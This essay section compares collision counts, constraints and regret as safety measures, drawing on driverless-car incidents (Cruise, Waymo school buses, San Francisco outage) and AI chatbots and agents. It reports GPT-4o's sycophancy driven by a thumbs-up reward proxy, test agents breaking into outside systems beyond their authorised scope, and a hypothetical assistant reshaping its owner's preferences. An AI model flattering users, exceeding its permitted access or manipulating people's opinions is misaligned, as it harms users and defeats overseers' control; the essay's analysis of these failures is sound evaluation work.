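On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after some crashes, and the updated version keeps it stopped in cases like this one. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further, and count the case as one of two that shut down driverless programmes.

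In a collision count, this is one crash, as it would have been if the car had stayed where it first stopped. Most proofs about safety filters assume a fallback that is safe wherever the machine uses it. Pulling over doesn't meet that assumption, because it is usually a good fallback but is dangerous when a person is under the car.

The physical standard can cover this case, because an engineer can forbid a car from moving while somebody is underneath. The car broke that rule because it misperceived its surroundings. Knowing exactly what everyone wanted would not have corrected that error, because a car that was sure it had been hit from the side would still have pulled over.

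Minimising regret can help if the car accounts for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose that blocking a lane loses 1 point and dragging a person loses 10,000. The car should then stay put unless the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. An engineer could get the same behaviour from a constraint that keeps the car still after a crash until it has ruled out a trapped person.

The case also shows how much the data depend on the operator. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Even complete reports can be misleading. Jang had a language model read operators' descriptions of crashes, including 26 in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party. The model identified only 7 of them, which Jang attributes to the way operators describe their crashes.

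### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

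Under a rule against collisions, this was a failure, although the car did well compared with Waymo's model driver. The best available policy is a stricter comparison, because a careful driver might have approached the school more slowly. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at about 15.9 mph would have stopped just short of her. Waymo's figures are approximate, so the exact margin is uncertain, but a slightly lower speed might have prevented the crash.

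NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether they keep to the speed limit. How the cars are meant to behave there matters more than the comparison with a driver already going 17 mph.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a school bus and passed close to children who were getting off.

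Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Both rules were sensible, but Waymo had to rank them. Its remedy was to stop the software from putting the need to keep clear of the bus ahead of waiting for it.

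The violations continued after Waymo had updated every car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

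The car was uncertain and asked a person, as assistance-game theory recommends. Asking is valuable only if the person is right often enough, as the off-switch calculations showed. The question was also about a fact that the car might have established for itself, not about anybody's preferences. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which suggests that human judgement is a poor benchmark.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are involved. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy. The problem therefore persisted, but the remedy may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the updated software was on the road for almost a year and the faulty software for only about three months.

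In its defence, Waymo says that none of the cars that improperly passed school buses hit anyone. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company says that its cars perform better around school buses than people do, and notes that human drivers in Austin had committed over 10,000 such violations a year. The city's school district had recorded 23 by Waymo cars by late January. But people drive far more cars past school buses, so the two figures can't be compared fairly without knowing how many times each group encountered one. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while the buses were running.

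A collision count includes none of these events, even though a student was crossing the street during one of them. All of them violated a constraint against passing the bus, which is already law. Regret would be much harder to calculate, because passing the bus does little harm when the pavement is empty but could kill a child who steps out. The average therefore depends on how often a child is there and the car fails to see her in time.

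### Stopping in the wrong place

A car that stands still can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

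Waymo cars also caused a "traffic meltdown" during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, KQED reports. The mayor has asked California to require proof that driverless cars can cope with large crowds and unusual traffic. In Dallas, a Waymo car partly blocked a fire engine's route to a burning apartment building, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

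In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to companies about cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked crews. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and said such scenes are not rare edge cases.

Regret would include the ambulance's delay only if θ included the patient's interests. A passenger might be happy to sit in a stationary car, and an empty car has no passenger. The designer must decide whose objectives count before anyone can say the car served people badly. An engineer who uses constraints also has to think of the ambulance, but she can write "do not block emergency vehicles" without knowing how the passenger would weigh the patient's life against arriving late.

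### More than one pass mark

Koopman argues that we can't judge whether driverless cars are safe enough from a single crash rate. In his thought experiment, all American cars become driverless and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. He thinks the public would be right to object. He proposes a standard with several thresholds, including average harm no worse than that of human drivers, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and obedience to traffic rules unless there is a good reason to break them.

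One objection is that rejecting the cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. Koopman is right that the pattern would matter, and engineers could probably fix a fault that regular. But a threshold that keeps a fleet off the road also harms people the fleet would have protected, and incident reports never record them. An evaluator who uses several constraints still needs to estimate the harm each one causes.

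Case records also cannot show that another criterion would have prevented these failures. Cruise's engineers did not need regret theory to know that dragging a person was bad, and engineers who used it could have made the same mistake about the crash. Failures that a criterion prevents usually leave no report. To compare the criteria fairly, researchers would have to build one fleet to each standard and run both on the same streets.

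### Software without a body

A chatbot can serve its users badly without violating a physical safety constraint such as collision avoidance. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

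In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

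This is a real example of a proxy that diverges from the objective. Someone about to stop taking a medicine she needs may enjoy an answer that praises her courage, but she would be better off with one that questions her decision. Her rating isn't enough to calculate the regret. Users who liked the update weren't necessarily all mistaken, since some may want encouragement more than advice.

As part of its response, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a model's release, even if other measurements looked good. This constraint doesn't require anyone to calculate regret, but testers still have to recognise a problem and decide how much of it to tolerate.

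Agents that use computers by themselves have a different limit, their authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions that somebody has permitted. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

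Authorised scope is a constraint, but not a physical one. An agent can violate it without any physical movement, and a command that is permitted on one computer may be a crime on another. Engineers can enforce part of the scope with something like a safety filter, for example by blocking every network address that isn't on an approved list.

If an engineer leaves a needed address off such a list, the agent merely can't do part of its job, whereas leaving a hazard out of an unsafe set may let the machine cause harm. The list still isn't a complete defence, because an agent might reach a forbidden system through a permitted one, or use a permitted system destructively, for example by deleting its files.

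### What auditors can check

Current safety standards mostly require manufacturers to find hazards and deal with them. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. An auditor can inspect the risk assessment, test the emergency stop, and measure how hard a robot presses on a person. ISO 13482 takes a similar approach to personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that help people walk. An auditor could use it to check whether the tidying robot tips over or traps fingers, but not to find out which papers its owner needs.

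UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. It calls for the developer to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The safety case can cover far more than collisions, and an assessor can challenge a missing hazard or weak evidence. But the standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a maximum regret. Waymo also relies on a safety case, and says its crash comparisons aren't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough.

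Regulators can act on a specific defect even when nobody has been hurt, as NHTSA did with the school buses. They have more trouble with a machine that is slightly worse at everything. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become more dangerous, but no single fault would justify a recall.

Even physical safety is hard to monitor at present. Operators must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow. These problems have fairly simple solutions, such as compulsory mileage reports. Regulators couldn't monitor regret just by requiring operators to report more data, because there is no accepted way to measure it in the field.

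### Stand-ins for regret

Companies can instead collect signs that a machine has served people badly. Complaints are the easiest to count, but they depend on people noticing the problem. Suppose one tidying robot never asks questions and shreds needed papers in 50 of 1,000 homes. At 30 points each, the total regret is 1,500, but only 10 households realise what happened and complain. Another robot asks everybody first. The regret is 1 point per home, or 1,000 in total, and 50 people complain about the interruptions. The second robot gets five times as many complaints, although its total regret is a third lower.

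Detection varies between places too. The Austin violations came to light largely because the school buses carried cameras, so a city without them might have reported far fewer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) raises a related problem with public incident databases. It calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the count includes near misses and software faults and covers several jurisdictions, while the mileage covers only California.

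Another possible measure is how often people override the machine. An override shows that somebody disagreed with the machine, but not who was right. The remote worker in the Austin case gave a wrong answer, and a good machine would sometimes have reason to doubt such answers. A low override rate is also ambiguous, because people may be satisfied, inattentive or unable to intervene. A company could even lower the rate by making the stop button harder to find.

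Users' later endorsement of advice may come closest to what regret is supposed to measure. A company could ask users whether the advice had helped a month after a conversation, instead of asking for a rating straight away. This might have caught some of the harm that GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings missed. However, people who were badly hurt or stopped using the product may not reply, and those who do reply rarely know what a better answer would have led to.

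Researchers could reduce that last bias by randomly assigning people different versions of an assistant and comparing how those people fare. They would still have to choose which outcome to compare. If they used people's later opinions, an assistant could score well by changing those opinions, like the assistant that taught its owner to prefer videos to books.
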